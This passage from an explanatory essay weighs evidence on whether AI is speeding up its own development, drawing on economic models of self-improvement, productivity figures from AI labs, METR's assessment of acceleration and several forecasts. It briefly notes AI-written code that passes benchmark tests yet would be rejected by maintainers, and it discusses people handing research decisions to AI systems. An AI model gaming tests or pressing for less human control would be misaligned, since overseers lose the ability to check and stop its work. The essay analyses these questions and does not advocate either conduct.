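| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.7 months | 16.2 months |
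| Third doubling | 9.5 months | 21.7 months |
| Ten doublings, about a thousandfold | 6.3 years | 53 years |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns, so Thorstad's main argument does not by itself rule out an explosion. In his example of computer chips, r is high, at about 5, because chip capacity doubled about 21 times over 43 years while research effort doubled about four times. There was no explosion because chips did not do the research. Thorstad could answer that r for chips falls as they approach their physical limits, and that the same could happen to software after a few doublings.

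*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast AI efficiency and research effort have grown, both of which are needed to estimate r. If both growth rates have been steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains range more widely, partly because some cover only pretraining. Different combinations of these estimates give very different values of r.

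| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort grows 3.3-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.77 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.6 | 0.92 |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The values fall on both sides of 1, so published data can't show whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down. Companies have published little about what they spend on research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power goes to running AI models as researchers. They also say estimates of the computing power used to train models since 2024 are uncertain.

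The simple model also assumes that AI does all the research. To account for partial automation, Cunningham's team multiply r by two other quantities: how much a more efficient algorithm raises a model's capability, and how much that capability adds to research effort. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips only if the product is above 1. Suppose r is 1.2, but making software 1 per cent more efficient adds only 0.5 per cent to research effort, because people and experiments still account for the rest. The product of all three is then 0.6, so progress slows unless people or chips are added.

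Using the data they had in September 2026, the team estimated that AI's contribution to its own improvement would become self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by 15 per cent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helped them implied a gain of about 9 per cent. Over ten points, productivity would quadruple at the 15 per cent rate but grow only about 2.4 times at the 9 per cent rate. This rough calculation put the effect below the threshold, but the gain per point appeared to be rising, and the team did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

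Computing power for experiments may be the most serious bottleneck. Cunningham's team cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If agents think of experiments faster than chips can run them, more agents will not help much. Agents might ease this limit by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Researchers have tried to measure how far extra labour can replace experiments, but the results were inconclusive.

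A loop could also speed up for a while and then stall, and Cunningham's team think such growth spurts are likely. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step's compute fell to zero, the total would only halve. The team expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

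### Code and productivity

The clearest change since Walsh wrote is that AI now writes code that engineers used to write themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of that code, while the engineer directed and reviewed the work. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

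Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, so the figure does not imply that research also increased eightfold. A model may write long programs where a person would have written short ones, and some of the code may be for tools that nobody would have bothered to build before. The extra code may also not be good enough for a person to accept. METR's *Notes* list a March 2026 study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

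In a July note, METR (2026) tries to estimate how much producing more code raises researchers' productivity. Under a standard economic formula, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold rise in code output raises their total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. These figures assume that new code is otherwise as useful as old code.

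Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, if the claim means that AI helps as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

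Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. They require developers to do some tasks without AI, and developers now avoid submitting tasks they would hate to do that way. One told METR (2026) that working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The remaining tasks are the ones where AI helps least, so the measured gain is too small.

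### Is AI research itself going faster?

Productivity gains matter to the loop premise only if they lead to better models sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to determine whether they do. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

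The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz) quotes METR's finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

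There are several reasons to treat the doubling with caution. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The index also relies heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

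New methods can also speed up AI progress, even if people develop all of them. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time that reasoning models appeared, when companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure tests models under tight limits that recent training has not focused on, which suggests that some of the gain is specific to what developers train for.

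Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions. McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to tell exactly how much.

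The report is still strong evidence against the claim that AI plays no part in improving AI, but much weaker evidence that AI improves AI on its own. Employees told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

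A twelvefold gain in productivity may be consistent with a doubled pace of progress. One estimate cited by Cunningham's team puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff therefore supply a third of research effort and computing power supplies most of the rest, then under the formula that METR applied to code, a twelvefold gain for staff becomes a 2.3-fold gain overall (12^(1/3)). The self-reports may be too high, but if they are roughly right, computing power is already limiting the loop.

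METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived. A doubled pace of progress also does not show that the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) argues that this depends on whether the effect of each improvement grows or shrinks as it passes through successive rounds of development. Progress can be rapid while the effects are shrinking, and the effects can start to grow before anyone notices an acceleration.

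### Forecasts and responsible scepticism

Mowshowitz thinks METR's report shows that fully automated AI research may be less than a year away. He quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. In February, before most of this evidence was available, METR published a simple model that predicted 99 per cent automation in about 2032.

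The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends what he calls responsible scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI capabilities are rising rapidly and does not dismiss current systems as parrots or confidently predict that deep learning will stall. They can still doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, that superintelligence will quickly follow, or that it will transform the world within a few years.

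Williams shares these doubts. Like Thorstad, he begins with the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that proponents are wrong about speed and scale. In his view, self-improvement may be slower than they expect, and superintelligence more uneven, but both could still be real. He also acknowledges that the sceptics' record is poor. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

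That record is a reason to trust confident sceptics less, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen. Predicting that a model will pass a test is different from predicting that r will stay above 1 through ten doublings. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's use of Turing applies here too, because a year of faster progress covers only a short stretch of the curve.

Williams also cites AI's recent proofs in mathematics to support the proponents' case. The proofs are good evidence that models can produce original ideas, but poor evidence of how quickly models could test ideas about AI. A model can check a proof in a few minutes on ordinary hardware, so it can make many attempts, whereas testing a new way to train a large model may take weeks on thousands of chips.

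### Does a loop directed by people count?

The systems that speed up research at Anthropic are task-driven. People decide what to investigate, assign the work and choose which model to train. A critic could call this ordinary engineering with better tools, since programmers have used computers to design computers for decades.

The singularity argument needs no more independence than this to get started. Good and Chalmers require only that each generation of systems make the next one better. The systems don't have to change their own weights or want to improve. Under the definition Cunningham's team use, an acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labour, so a fixed number of people could stay in charge throughout. Drexler's collection of AI services, some of which develop new services, would also qualify.

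Keeping people in the loop limits how quickly AI can be improved, as Gwern argued about tools, because even instantaneous AI work has to wait for their decisions. To go beyond that limit, people would have to decide faster, decide less often or hand over more of the decisions. Competition gives companies a reason to hand them over, but while people direct the work, they can also stop it. Chalmers made his argument conditional on nobody stopping it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

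To produce superintelligence, the loop would also have to improve abilities beyond those needed for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to make algorithms more efficient, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research for the loop to accelerate. A company's AI systems could therefore improve faster and faster at programming and mathematics, while skills that are hard to check or short of data improved much more slowly. Those systems might eventually find better ways to train the other skills. If they did not, there would be an explosion in AI research without a system that far outperformed people in virtually every domain.
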